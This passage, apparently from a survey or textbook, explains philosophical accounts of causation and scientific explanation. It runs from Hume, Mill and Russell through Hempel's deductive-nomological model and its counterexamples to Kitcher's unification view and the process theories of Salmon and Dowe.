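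Newton's position on gravity now looked like the normal one. Hume thought that we can at most trace many particular effects to a few general causes, whose own causes will stay hidden. He listed elasticity, gravity, cohesion and the communication of motion by impulse as the probable stopping points. Leibniz had wanted to explain gravity by impulse, that is, by bodies pushing on one another. If Hume was right, such a mechanism would have replaced one regularity that we cannot explain with another.

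### Mill's definition

Mill said that to explain an individual fact is to identify its cause, which he took to mean "stating the law or laws of causation" that the fact exemplifies. In his example, we explain a great fire by proving that a spark fell into a heap of combustible material. He cites no law here, so he must have thought the law was too familiar to need stating. Hempel later gave a similar answer to Scriven's story about the spilt ink.

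Mill refined Hume's view that causation is regular succession. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had objected that, on such a view, night causes day, because day has always followed night. Mill answered that a cause must be followed by its effect *unconditionally*, whatever else may be true. Day follows night only if the sun rises, and if the sun had always been up, it would always have been day. The cause of day is the presence of the sun with nothing opaque in the way.

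A single event is rarely enough to guarantee another. Suppose a man eats a certain dish and dies. Other people eat it and live, so his death must also have depended on his constitution, his state of health and perhaps even the air that day. Mill concluded that the real cause is the sum of all the conditions, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would have saved the man. Conditions can also be long-standing. The earth is among the conditions of a stone's sinking in water, although it was there long before anyone threw the stone. People call one condition "the cause" to suit their purposes.

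Laws need explaining too, and Mill thought that we explain a law by deducing it from more general ones. He described three ways of doing this:

| What the explanation does | Mill's example |
|---|---|
| Splits a joint effect into the laws of its separate causes | A planet's orbit results from its tendency to move in a straight line and its attraction to the sun. |
| Finds a link between a cause and a remote effect | Touching an object changes the state of a nerve, and the change in the nerve produces a sensation. |
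| Brings several laws under one | The fall of a stone and the motion of the moon are both cases of gravitation. |

The first way needs facts as well as laws. Under the same two laws, a planet that moves in an ellipse would move in a parabola if the forces were in a different proportion, so we also have to know which forces are present and how strong they are. Mill called such facts "collocations".

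The second way shows why the deeper laws are more reliable. Soldiers in battle sometimes receive wounds without feeling them, so the nerve can change without a sensation. People who have lost a limb still feel pain that seems to come from it, so the sensation can occur without the touch. A law from touch to sensation fails whenever either link fails, and Mill said it was twice as likely to fail as each link. That is nearly right if the links fail independently and rarely. If each fails with probability $p$, the chain fails with probability $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$, or about 2 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent.

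In the third kind of explanation, the general law does not cause the special one. Mill insisted that the fall of bodies on earth is a *case* of gravitation, and that only confused thinkers suppose gravitation in general causes it. He therefore accepted the necessity thesis for particular facts but not for laws. He also denied that explanation makes nature less mysterious, since explaining one law by another is "but substituting one mystery for another". The new mystery may even be stranger, as when scientists trace the familiar fall of heavy bodies to an attraction between all particles of matter.

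### Physics as description

Some scientists concluded that if a law only records what regularly happens, stating it explains nothing. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), described science as an economy of thought. For example, a formula for falling bodies saves us from remembering a long table of distances and times. Mach wanted to replace talk of cause and effect with mathematical functions that show how measurable quantities depend on one another. The English statistician Karl Pearson, in *The Grammar of Science* (1892), held that science describes how our perceptions follow one another but does not explain why they must.

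The French physicist Pierre Duhem reached a similar view of physics for a different reason. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he took explaining to mean uncovering the reality beneath appearances. Physicists who tried to do that would first have to settle what matter is, so their theories would be only as secure as their metaphysics. He thought that a physical theory should instead represent experimental laws as simply and completely as possible. Duhem required roughly the same of an explanation as Leibniz had, and agreed with him that a mathematical law does not meet that requirement. Mill required less, so he could count derivations from such laws as explanations.

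### Russell against causes

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1912–13), called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that had survived, like the monarchy, because people wrongly thought it harmless. His best attempt to state the law precisely was that for any event $e_1$ there is an event $e_2$ and a time interval $\tau$ such that whenever $e_1$ occurs, $e_2$ follows after $\tau$.

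There must be an interval between a cause and its effect, because between any two instants there is always another, so the cause cannot end at one instant and the effect begin at the very next. Suppose instead that the cause lasts for a while, right up to the effect. If it changes during that time, only its last part touches the effect, and then only the last part of that part, and so on without end. If it does not change, it is odd that it should exist for a while without producing the effect and then suddenly produce it.

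If time passes between a cause and its effect, something can interfere. For example, a man puts a penny in a slot machine, and an earthquake overturns the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to include the surroundings in the cause, but the more we include, the less likely it is that the same cause will ever occur again. A cause described fully enough to guarantee its effect happens only once, so the principle "same cause, same effect" has no repeated cause to apply to.

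This is a serious difficulty for Mill, who held that the whole cause includes every condition. He proposed to cover all the negative conditions with one phrase, "the absence of preventing or counteracting causes". With this phrase, the penny still counts as a cause on days without earthquakes, but the phrase contains the word "cause" and so cannot help define it.

Russell also argued that advanced sciences contain something better. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, Newton's law gives the acceleration of each body $i$:

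$$\frac{d^2 \mathbf{x}_i}{dt^2} = \sum_{j \neq i} G\, m_j\, \frac{\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i}{|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i|^3}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the position of body $i$, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. Given every position and velocity at one moment, these equations fix the positions at other moments, both earlier and later. Reversing the direction of time leaves the equations unchanged. The future therefore "determines" the past exactly as the past determines the future, and nothing in the equations identifies one state as the cause of another. On this view, the equations are what stays constant in nature, and no particular event ever needs to recur.

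Russell allowed us to say that striking a match causes it to light, meaning that a struck match usually lights, though a damp one may not. He accepted that night is the cause of day in this sense, since day follows night.

### What survived of causation

Russell exaggerated when he said that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences. Jovanović and Lazarević cite the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Christopher Hitchcock, who found the word in physics journals and objected that gravitational astronomy, Russell's example, is an unusual branch of physics. Even if the word did disappear from fundamental physics, that would not make causes unreal. When physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and began explaining it by the motion of particles, they did not conclude that nothing is hot. Causal relations might likewise depend entirely on physical facts that are not causal.

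The time symmetry of the equations is harder to reconcile with causation, which seems to run in one direction. Many philosophers look for that direction elsewhere in physics, for example in the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase. Physicists have also found processes involving the weak nuclear force that violate time symmetry, but it is not obvious that these have much to do with everyday causes, such as those that light matches or break windows.

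Jovanović and Lazarević think that the dilemma about recurring events is Russell's stronger argument, and that Lewis escapes it by using Hume's "other words". The claim that this ticket would not have come out without this penny can be true even if nothing quite like this ever happens again. But the escape creates a problem for anyone who wanted causes to be nothing more than regular sequences, because they must now explain what makes such a counterfactual true. Lewis uses laws of nature to explain it.

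Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, sympathise with Russell's principle that philosophers should take their picture of the world from science. In 1913 it was reasonable to expect that physics would eventually absorb the other sciences, but they think it no longer is. Scientists also still appeal to causes, so a philosopher who follows Russell's principle is in no position to tell them to stop, though Russell did not draw this consequence. Ross and Spurrett therefore try to save something close to Russell's conclusion while explaining why causal ideas remain useful to scientists.

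In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the American philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave a more direct reason for keeping causes. An insurer for teachers had written to her that its policyholders lived longer on average than other insured people. Buying a policy would be a foolish way to try to live longer, while quitting smoking is a sensible one. Both are associated with longer life, so we cannot tell the good strategy from the bad one using only laws about what is associated with what. Cartwright concluded that we need causal laws to mark the difference, and that the difference is as objective as anything in science.

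Russell's own account of action shows the problem. He suggested that an act of will "operates" when some law ensures that what is willed usually follows similar acts in similar circumstances. Teachers who bought policies because they wanted long lives would usually live long, so their decision would seem to "operate".

The policy would presumably make no difference among people with the same job, income and health, so comparing only such people might repair the regularity. Cartwright replied that we have to know which factors to hold fixed, namely the other causes of long life. If we hold the wrong ones fixed, such as the state of a smoker's lungs, smoking may look harmless.

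## Does deriving an event from laws explain it?

Russell thought physicists had laws and no longer needed causes. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and a description of the circumstances. They said the idea was not new and quoted Mill in support, but tried to state exactly what conditions such a deduction must meet.

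### The deductive-nomological model

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass. Some statements in this explanation describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass and stands in hot water. Others are laws about how mercury and glass expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

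On the deductive-nomological (DN) model, every explanation of an event has this form:

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

The sentences above the line are the explanans. Each $C$ states a condition and each $L$ states a law ("nomological" means roughly "having to do with laws"). The explanandum $E$ is a sentence describing the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

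1. The explanandum follows deductively from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction needs it.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. Every sentence in the explanans is true.

The third requirement follows from the first, since premises that entail an observable event have at least one testable consequence. For the fourth, Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring that the evidence strongly support the premises, rather than that the premises be true. But then an explanation could be correct until someone found contrary evidence, and incorrect afterwards. They thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct.

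A DN explanation has the same form as a prediction. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and their present positions and velocities can deduce where Mars will be next year. The deduction is a prediction if she makes it now and an explanation if she makes it after the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event.

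Many everyday explanations fail this test. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have deduced the accident from that fact alone. Sometimes we could easily supply the missing premises, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. In other cases we cannot, as when a critic traces the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis. Hempel and Oppenheim allow at most that such a critic has found a correlation worth investigating.

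### Explaining with probabilities

The 1948 paper left out laws that hold only for a certain percentage of cases. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, extended his account to them. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a streptococcus infection recover if they take penicillin, and John Jones took penicillin and recovered. We cannot deduce that he recovered, because one patient in ten does not recover. But the law and the fact that he took penicillin make his recovery highly probable, and Hempel counted this as an *inductive-statistical* (IS) explanation. On his account, citing the penicillin would not explain the recovery if the probability were below one half.

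Hempel required a high probability because he thought an explanation helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. A deduction shows that the event was certain given the premises, and an argument that gives the event a high probability comes closest to that.

Further information can undermine a statistical argument, whereas a valid deduction remains valid whatever else we learn. Suppose Jones's infection was of a kind that resists penicillin, and that few patients with it recover. One argument with true premises then makes his recovery probable, and another makes it improbable. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to take account of everything relevant that we know about the case.

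The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon objected to the high-probability requirement because improbable events sometimes seem to have good explanations. If a drug cures only one patient in five and nobody recovers without it, the drug seems to explain the few recoveries, but on Hempel's account it does not.

### Why Hempel would not start from causes

Hempel would not take the notion of cause for granted, so he did not adopt the simpler view that one thing helps to explain another if and only if it is one of the other's causes. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, links this reluctance to Hume. If regularities are our only evidence for causal claims, it seems we should define causes through laws rather than the reverse.

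Hempel and Oppenheim had no objection to causal explanations, which they regarded as deductions from laws. In their view, the conditions in a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation jointly "cause" the event in the sense that, according to the laws, an event of that kind occurs whenever conditions of that kind do.

Hempel relied on this view when he replied to Scriven's story of the knee and the spilt ink. He argued that the word "caused" tacitly claims a law. Scriven's explanation is a single sentence, not an argument, and it mentions no law. If it is complete as it stands, an explanation need not meet the first two requirements. But if Scriven had said only that his knee hit the desk and then the inkwell tipped over, he would have described two events in order without explaining the second. Hempel thought that the tacit law makes the difference between this description and an explanation.

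The law is hard to state. Inkwells do not tip over whenever a knee hits a desk, so a true law would have to specify the force of the blow, the shape of the inkwell and much else that Scriven may not have known. As Kitcher points out, Hempel can distinguish what a speaker says from the ideal explanation behind it. On this view, Scriven can give some information about a full deduction without being able to produce it.

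This makes the DN model a description of ideal explanations, which is harder to refute with everyday examples. But Hempel's reply persuades only those who already believe that every causal claim implies a law. Even if they are right, the law may not be what makes Scriven's sentence explanatory. Someone who wonders why there is ink on the carpet learns the answer from hearing about the knee, and learns little more from hearing that an unspecified law covers the case.

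### The flagpole and its shadow

Other critics granted Hempel's requirement that an explanation deduce the event from laws, but argued that meeting it is not enough. In the 1960s the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger pointed to arguments that meet all of Hempel's requirements without explaining their conclusions.

Suppose that a flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that just passes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. If $h$ is the height of the pole, $s$ the length of the shadow and $\theta$ the elevation of the sun, then

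$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta} = \frac{10}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 17.3 \text{ metres}.$$

This deduction explains why the shadow is 17.3 metres long. But we can also start from the shadow and deduce the height of the pole:

$$h = s\tan\theta \approx 17.3 \times 0.577 \approx 10 \text{ metres}.$$

The second deduction is also valid, relies on the same law about light, and has true premises that anyone can test. A surveyor could use it to measure the pole, but it does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. In a story by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, someone builds a tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, but there the builder's intention, not the shadow, explains the height. The same law also lets us deduce the sun's elevation from the pole and its shadow, but they do not explain why the sun is at that elevation.

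The example shows that the first requirement, deducibility, is not enough to determine the direction of an explanation. An equation relating three quantities lets us deduce any one of them from the other two. The other requirements do not help, because the law and the facts are the same in both directions. Aristotle found the same problem in his two arguments about the planets.

Requiring the conditions to come before the event does not repair the model. Light that passes the top of the pole does take about 67 billionths of a second to travel the 20 metres to the tip of the shadow. But we can deduce the pole's height at one minute past noon from the length of its shadow at noon and the fact that flagpoles do not grow or shrink within a minute. The shadow comes first in this case, but it still does not explain the height.

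### The man who takes birth-control pills

Salmon gave an example with a different fault:

- All males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant.
- John Jones is a male who has regularly taken birth-control pills.
- Therefore, John Jones fails to get pregnant.

This argument is valid and we can suppose that its premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome, which would have been the same without them. The argument still meets Hempel and Oppenheim's second requirement, that the deduction need the law, because the conclusion would not follow without the first premise. The second requirement is therefore not enough to ensure that the law is relevant to the outcome.

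Like a law, the first premise has no exceptions and supports counterfactuals, since other men would not have become pregnant if they had taken the pills. A defender of the model could still deny that it is a law, but would need a principled reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Hempel could not easily give one, because he had no satisfactory definition of a law.

Salmon argued that neither argument explains its conclusion because neither cites a cause. The pole causes the shadow, but the shadow does not cause the pole's height, nor does taking the pills prevent Jones from getting pregnant.

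Requiring explanations to cite causes would not have solved Hempel and Oppenheim's problem, because their definition of a cause has the same defects. Whenever the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and an upright pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres on level ground, the pole is 10 metres high. By their definition, the shadow and the position of the sun jointly "cause" the height of the pole. The two examples therefore count against their regularity view of causation as well as the DN model. Anyone who accepts Salmon's diagnosis needs a better account of causation, which Salmon later tried to provide.

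### Explanation as unification

Other philosophers kept the idea that explanations are deductions and looked for a missing ingredient other than causation. They began with a puzzle about how laws are explained, which Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed but not solved. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which can be deduced from them at least approximately. Kepler's laws can also be deduced from a premise that joins them to Boyle's law about gases, but that deduction explains nothing.

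In 1974 the American philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws account for Kepler's laws, the tides and the fall of bodies near the earth, so someone who accepts them has fewer separate regularities to take as given. Combining Kepler's laws with Boyle's law in one statement does not reduce the number. But since "and" can turn any two laws into a single sentence, Friedman needed a way to count laws, and Kitcher found technical faults in his method.

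Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. An *argument pattern* is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling the blanks and a statement of which lines are premises and how the other lines follow from them. One of his examples is the pattern that Gregor Mendel used to explain heredity, which in simplified form goes as follows:

1. A gene comes in two forms, $A$ and $a$.
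2. Organisms with $AA$ or $Aa$ have trait $P$, and those with $aa$ have trait $P'$.
3. The parents have certain combinations of these forms.
4. A parent passes on each of its two copies of the gene with probability ½.
5. So the offspring should have the combinations in certain proportions.
6. So the offspring should have the traits in certain proportions.

If both parents are $Aa$, the expected proportions of $AA$, $Aa$ and $aa$ offspring are ¼, ½ and ¼, so three quarters should have trait $P$. A biologist can use the same pattern for the height of peas, the colour of their seeds and many other features by putting different traits in the blanks.

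Kitcher also requires patterns to be *stringent*, meaning that they must strictly limit which arguments fit them. Otherwise unification would be too easy, because we could derive everything we believe from a single pattern, "$\alpha$, therefore $\alpha$", by putting any sentence in place of $\alpha$. Mendel's pattern is more stringent because only names of genes, traits and organisms can fill its blanks.

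Kitcher's *explanatory store*, $E(K)$, is the set of derivations that best unifies $K$, the set of statements that scientists accept at a given time. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent argument patterns. A derivation is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to the store, so we cannot assess it on its own, whereas on Hempel's view we could. Kitcher gives no general rule for weighing the number of patterns against their stringency or the number of conclusions, but he thinks the comparison is clear in the problem cases.

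### Recovering the direction without causes

We already explain the sizes of things such as flagpoles, mountains, stars and animals by describing how they came into existence and how they have changed since. Kitcher argues that if we also explained sizes by shadows, we would have one more pattern of explanation but no new conclusions about size. If we used shadows instead, we would reach fewer conclusions, because an object in the dark casts no shadow. Either way our beliefs would be less unified, so the deduction from shadow to height does not belong in the explanatory store.

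A defender of deriving sizes from shadows could reply that even an unlit tower has a *disposition* to cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lit it. We could then deduce the size of a pane of clear glass from the shadow it would cast if someone painted it, and the size of an embryo's gut from the shadow it would cast if someone unrolled it. Kitcher accepts that one might find some such disposition for every object, but he argues that these dispositions have too little in common to belong to a single pattern. He allows patterns to use only terms that let us generalise from observed cases to new ones, and a list of unrelated dispositions joined by "or" is not such a term.

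He treats irrelevant factors similarly. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined a magician who casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All such "hexed" salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample will. But chemists can derive the same result from the structure of salt and water, and their derivation also covers salt that nobody has hexed. The hexing pattern yields fewer conclusions on its own, and adds none when combined with the chemical pattern. Likewise, whatever explains why other men do not get pregnant also covers the man who takes birth-control pills.

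In these arguments Kitcher compares our present explanations only with the obvious alternatives. He admits that a more radical reorganisation of our beliefs might include the shadow derivation and be just as unified. If so, he says, we were wrong to think the derivation was not an explanation.

### Which "because" comes first?

Kitcher accepts that the shadow depends causally on the pole, but he thinks we judge that it does because of how we have organised our explanations. This is what he means by saying that the "because" of causation derives from the "because" of explanation. Few people could describe the patterns that unify their beliefs, but he thinks they can make causal judgements without doing so. In his view, earlier generations came to see some things as depending on others as they tried to systematise what they knew, and children learn the results when they learn to talk about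 causes.

On an alternative view, we discover causes by experiment and then use them to explain. Kitcher argues that we could not have acquired all our causal knowledge this way. For example, when two billiard balls collide on a transparent table lit from above, their shadows meet on the floor below, and both the balls and the shadows change direction. We believe that the collision diverted the balls, but not that one shadow diverted the other.

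If an experimenter keeps the balls apart, neither the balls nor the shadows change direction, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two claims. A better experiment would let the balls collide while a lamp under the table removes one of the shadows. The other shadow would still change direction. But we know this experiment is better only because we already know what shadows depend on. Cartwright's example of the insured teachers raised a similar difficulty.

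Kitcher's argument shows that experimenters need some causal beliefs before they begin, but not that these beliefs come from attempts to unify knowledge. People might also acquire some of them by pushing and pulling things and noticing what happens.

### Explaining the past by the future

In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, Barnes (1992) argues that unification cannot account for the direction of explanation, and that Kitcher's theory therefore fails because of a problem like the one Hempel's faced. The problem arises because Newton's equations are time-symmetric, a feature Russell had emphasised.

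If we ignore influences from outside the solar system, we can deduce where the planets will be in a year from their masses and their present positions and velocities. We can also deduce their present positions from their masses and their positions and velocities a year from now. Both deductions use the same laws and the same kind of premises. The two patterns of argument yield equally many conclusions and are equally stringent, so unification provides no reason to prefer one of them. Yet we think that the present state of the planets helps to explain their future state, not the reverse.

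One response is that fundamental physics favours neither direction of explanation. Accepting this would mean abandoning one of the ordinary causal judgments that Kitcher hoped to recover. Yet he seems committed to this response, since he said that if an equally unified alternative existed, we would have been wrong to reject the derivations it includes.

Mulnix, in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, defends Kitcher's approach against this objection and another of Barnes's. A unificationist might also look outside the solar system for the direction of explanation. We can predict from a rough description of an egg's fall onto a stone floor that it will break, but to work out the details of the fall from the broken egg, we might need the exact state of every fragment. Explaining later events by earlier ones might therefore unify our beliefs better overall, even though it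 has no advantage for the planets. But then the direction of explanation among the planets would depend on facts about eggs and similar things, which seem to have nothing to do with planets.

### Causes that nobody has systematised

An asteroid that struck the earth about 66 million years ago helped kill off the dinosaurs. Nobody existed then with beliefs to unify, but we would still say that the dinosaurs died out because of the impact. If explanations depended on the beliefs people hold at a given time, it would be hard to see how this could have been true before anyone discovered it.

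Kitcher says that what people accept at a given time determines only which explanations are *acceptable*. A *correct* explanation is one that would end up in the explanatory store if science continued indefinitely and scientists always revised their views rationally. The asteroid can therefore be part of the correct explanation even though nobody knew about it for millions of years.

Lewis also objected that if the world's events have many unrelated causes, someone determined to unify everything might produce a neat set of derivations that leaves out some of the real causes. Kitcher replies that this could not happen in the limit of inquiry, because there are no causal truths independent of our search for order. He allows that scientists might try to unify their beliefs forever and still need many patterns, so he does not assume that the world will turn out to be simple.

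On Kitcher's view, the claim that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs is true because scientists would eventually settle on that explanation. This reverses what we ordinarily believe, which is that scientists who follow the evidence will settle on that explanation because the asteroid killed the dinosaurs.

The reply also has trouble with causes that leave no evidence. Suppose a car skids on a patch of ice on an empty road, and the ice melts before anyone sees it. If no trace of the ice survives, scientists may never be able to include it in an explanation, however long they investigate. Most people would still say that the ice caused the skid. Kitcher can ask them how we could know about causes that are independent of our explanations, but our inability to find out about the ice does not show that it made no difference to the car.

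## Can statistics or physical processes show what explains what?

Kitcher kept Hempel's idea that explanations are deductions and added a test for which deductions explain, but Salmon gave up the idea. A valid argument stays valid when someone adds a premise that has nothing to do with the conclusion, but citing an irrelevant factor makes an explanation bad. Salmon therefore thought a theory of explanation should begin with relevance. He tried to define relevance through probabilities, and when that failed he turned to the physical processes that connect causes with their effects.

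### Relevance as a difference in probability

Arguments from probabilities can have the same fault as the argument about the man who takes birth-control pills. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gave the example of someone who takes vitamin C and gets over a cold within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but people recover just as often without it.

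On Salmon's account, a why-question about an individual already places it in some class $A$, such as people with colds, and asks why it also has some property $B$, such as recovering within a week. Another property $C$ is *statistically relevant* to $B$ within $A$ if it changes the probability of $B$:

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Vitamin C is irrelevant to recovery among people with colds. Birth-control pills are irrelevant to pregnancy among men but relevant among women.

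To explain why a member of $A$ has $B$, Salmon required a *homogeneous partition* of $A$. This divides $A$ into cells so that each member belongs to exactly one cell, the probability of $B$ differs from cell to cell, and no further division of any cell would change that probability. The division must not depend on knowing the outcome, because otherwise we could always split $A$ into the members that have $B$ and those that do not. A statistical-relevance (SR) explanation then consists of the probability of $B$ in the whole class, its probability in each cell, and the individual's cell.

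One of Salmon's examples was recovery from a streptococcus infection. Suppose that only two factors matter, treatment with penicillin and whether the strain resists it, and that the figures are as follows:

| Patient | Probability of quick recovery |
|---|---|
| Treated, non-resistant strain | 0.9 |
| Treated, resistant strain | 0.2 |
| Untreated, non-resistant strain | 0.2 |
| Untreated, resistant strain | 0.2 |

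The last three groups have the same probability of recovery, so they form a single cell. If 60 per cent of patients are in the first group, the probability of quick recovery among all patients is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

Suppose Ann took penicillin for a non-resistant infection and recovered quickly. The SR explanation of her recovery gives the overall probability of quick recovery (0.62) and the probability in each of the two cells (0.9 and 0.2), and places her in the cell with 0.9. It shows that penicillin matters only if the strain is not resistant.

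### Explaining improbable events

Suppose Ben had no treatment and also recovered quickly. His cell has a recovery probability of 0.2, well below the 0.62 for patients in general, so learning which cell he belongs to makes his recovery more surprising. Hempel required a high probability and could not count this as an explanation, but Salmon did, because if the cell is homogeneous, nothing distinguishes Ben beforehand from the four in five who do not recover quickly, and there is nothing more to find out. The correct explanation is that his recovery was an improbable event that happens in one case out of five.

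Salmon made the same point using a game with two biased pennies. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the players use them equally often, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. If the penny biased towards tails lands heads, identifying the penny lowers the probability of that result from 0.5 to 0.1. If the players add a fair penny and it lands heads, identifying it leaves the probability at 0.5. Salmon held that we have an explanation in both cases, because we have found all the factors that matter.

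As a result, the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. If Carl was in the same cell as Ann but did not recover quickly, the same facts explain both her quick recovery and his lack of one. Salmon accepted this, but admitted that many people would find it odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an alternative view, that a statistical theory explains why the probability has the value it does, but not why one individual recovered and another did not.

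Salmon's view is easier to accept for radioactive decay than for infections. According to standard physics, no hidden difference determines which uranium atom in a sample will decay in the next minute. But most doctors would suspect some further difference between Ann and Carl, such as in their immune systems. Salmon called a class "epistemically homogeneous" when we suspect that such a difference exists but do not know what it is. An explanation that uses such a class is the best available for now, and it may later be replaced by one that makes the outcome much more or much less probable.

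### Why frequencies do not reveal causes

A falling barometer is statistically relevant to storms but does not explain them. To exclude it, Salmon used the idea of *screening off*, which he took from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Once we know that the atmospheric pressure has dropped, learning that the barometer has fallen does not change the probability of a storm:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{pressure drops, barometer falls}) = P(\text{storm} \mid \text{pressure drops}).$$

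Once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm. The pressure still matters once we know the reading, because the barometer may be faulty and a storm is more likely if the pressure has really dropped. The pressure therefore screens off the barometer reading from the storm, and Salmon's rule was to omit any screened-off factor from an explanation. He noted that the rule did not require a separate notion of cause.

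But different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. Write $L$ for the drop in pressure, $B$ for the fall of the barometer and $S$ for the storm. We believe that $L$ is a common cause of $B$ and $S$. Imagine instead a causal chain in which falling barometers lower the pressure, and the low pressure brings storms. The probability that all three events occur is

$$\underbrace{P(L)\,P(B \mid L)\,P(S \mid L)}_{\text{common cause}} = P(B, L)\,P(S \mid L) = \underbrace{P(B)\,P(L \mid B)\,P(S \mid L)}_{\text{chain}}.$$

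The same holds for every other combination of the events occurring or not occurring. Each structure could produce any frequencies that the other could, so no amount of frequency data alone can tell us which is right. In both structures the pressure screens off the barometer, although in the chain the barometer would be a real but remote cause of the storm. Salmon's rule would therefore exclude remote causes as well as mere symptoms.

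We know that barometers do not cause low pressure because we can push the needle down and see that the weather stays the same. Salmon relied on this sort of knowledge when he argued that the people who put up the flagpole screen off its shadow, since we can remove the shadow with mirrors or extra lamps and the pole will still be there. This is a good reason to think that the shadow does not explain the pole, but it comes from intervening, not just from recording how often things occur together.

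### Baseballs and shadows

By the time he wrote *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon had concluded that we cannot define causation in terms of statistics. In his new *causal-mechanical* model, we explain an event by showing how it fits into a network of causal processes and interactions. Some of these lead up to the event, and others make up the event itself.

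A *process*, in Salmon's sense, is anything that keeps some continuity of character over time, such as a flying baseball or a moving shadow. If a pitcher scuffs the ball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball until it reaches the batter, but if a shadow passes over a bump in the road, its edge bends at the bump and then straightens. Salmon calls such a change a *mark*. A process transmits a mark from one place to another if a single local interaction introduces the mark and the mark is then present at every point in between without further intervention. A *causal process* can transmit a mark, whether or not it ever does, while a *pseudo-process*, such as the movement of a shadow, cannot.

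Physicists need this distinction too. If someone turns a powerful lamp, the spot of light on a distant wall may move faster than light. This does not violate Einstein's theory of relativity, because the spot cannot carry a message along the wall. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red there, but the spot is white again once it moves past the filter.

A *causal interaction* occurs when two processes meet and each undergoes a lasting change that it would not have undergone otherwise. Cars that collide are dented, for example, whereas two beams of light that cross continue unchanged. An explanation of a collision between billiard balls would trace their paths and describe what happens when they meet.

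This model suits collisions better than gravity. In Newton's theory, the sun acts on the planets across empty space. If every causal influence has to travel continuously from place to place, that theory seems to explain nothing, as Leibniz complained. In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) replied that we can treat a falling body as interacting continuously with the earth's gravitational field. He added that in general relativity the fall needs no interaction, because the body is following the local structure of space and time.

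### From marks to conserved quantities

Salmon came to think that his test gave the wrong answer about some shadows. Suppose an overhanging branch dents the roof of a passing truck. At the same moment, the truck's shadow meets the branch's shadow and changes shape, and it keeps the new shape as it moves down the road. The shadow seems to have acquired a mark and transmitted it. Kitcher had described a similar case.

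The test also excludes some genuine causal processes. Salmon's definition depends on how a process would behave without other interactions, but a sound wave could not exist without continual interactions in the air, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains. Phil Dowe argued in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* that Salmon's theory was also circular and, at a crucial point, too vague. Salmon himself was dissatisfied that his definitions relied on counterfactuals, whose truth he thought depended too much on context for an objective account of causation.

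Dowe proposed to replace marks with *conserved quantities*, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay the same in any system isolated from its surroundings. His theory has two definitions:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is a crossing of such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

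The truck has energy and momentum. Its shadow has a shape and a speed, but neither is a conserved quantity, so the shadow is not a causal process even if its shape changes permanently.

In 1994 Salmon adopted a version of this theory that required a causal process to *transmit* a conserved quantity, that is, to keep a fixed amount of it between interactions with no outside supply. He meant this to exclude the spot of light on the wall, which seems to have energy wherever it goes, but only because the lamp keeps supplying it. Dowe replied that the energy belongs to the successive patches of wall, which do not add up to a single object. Salmon objected that Dowe was relying on an unexplained notion of what makes something the same object over time.

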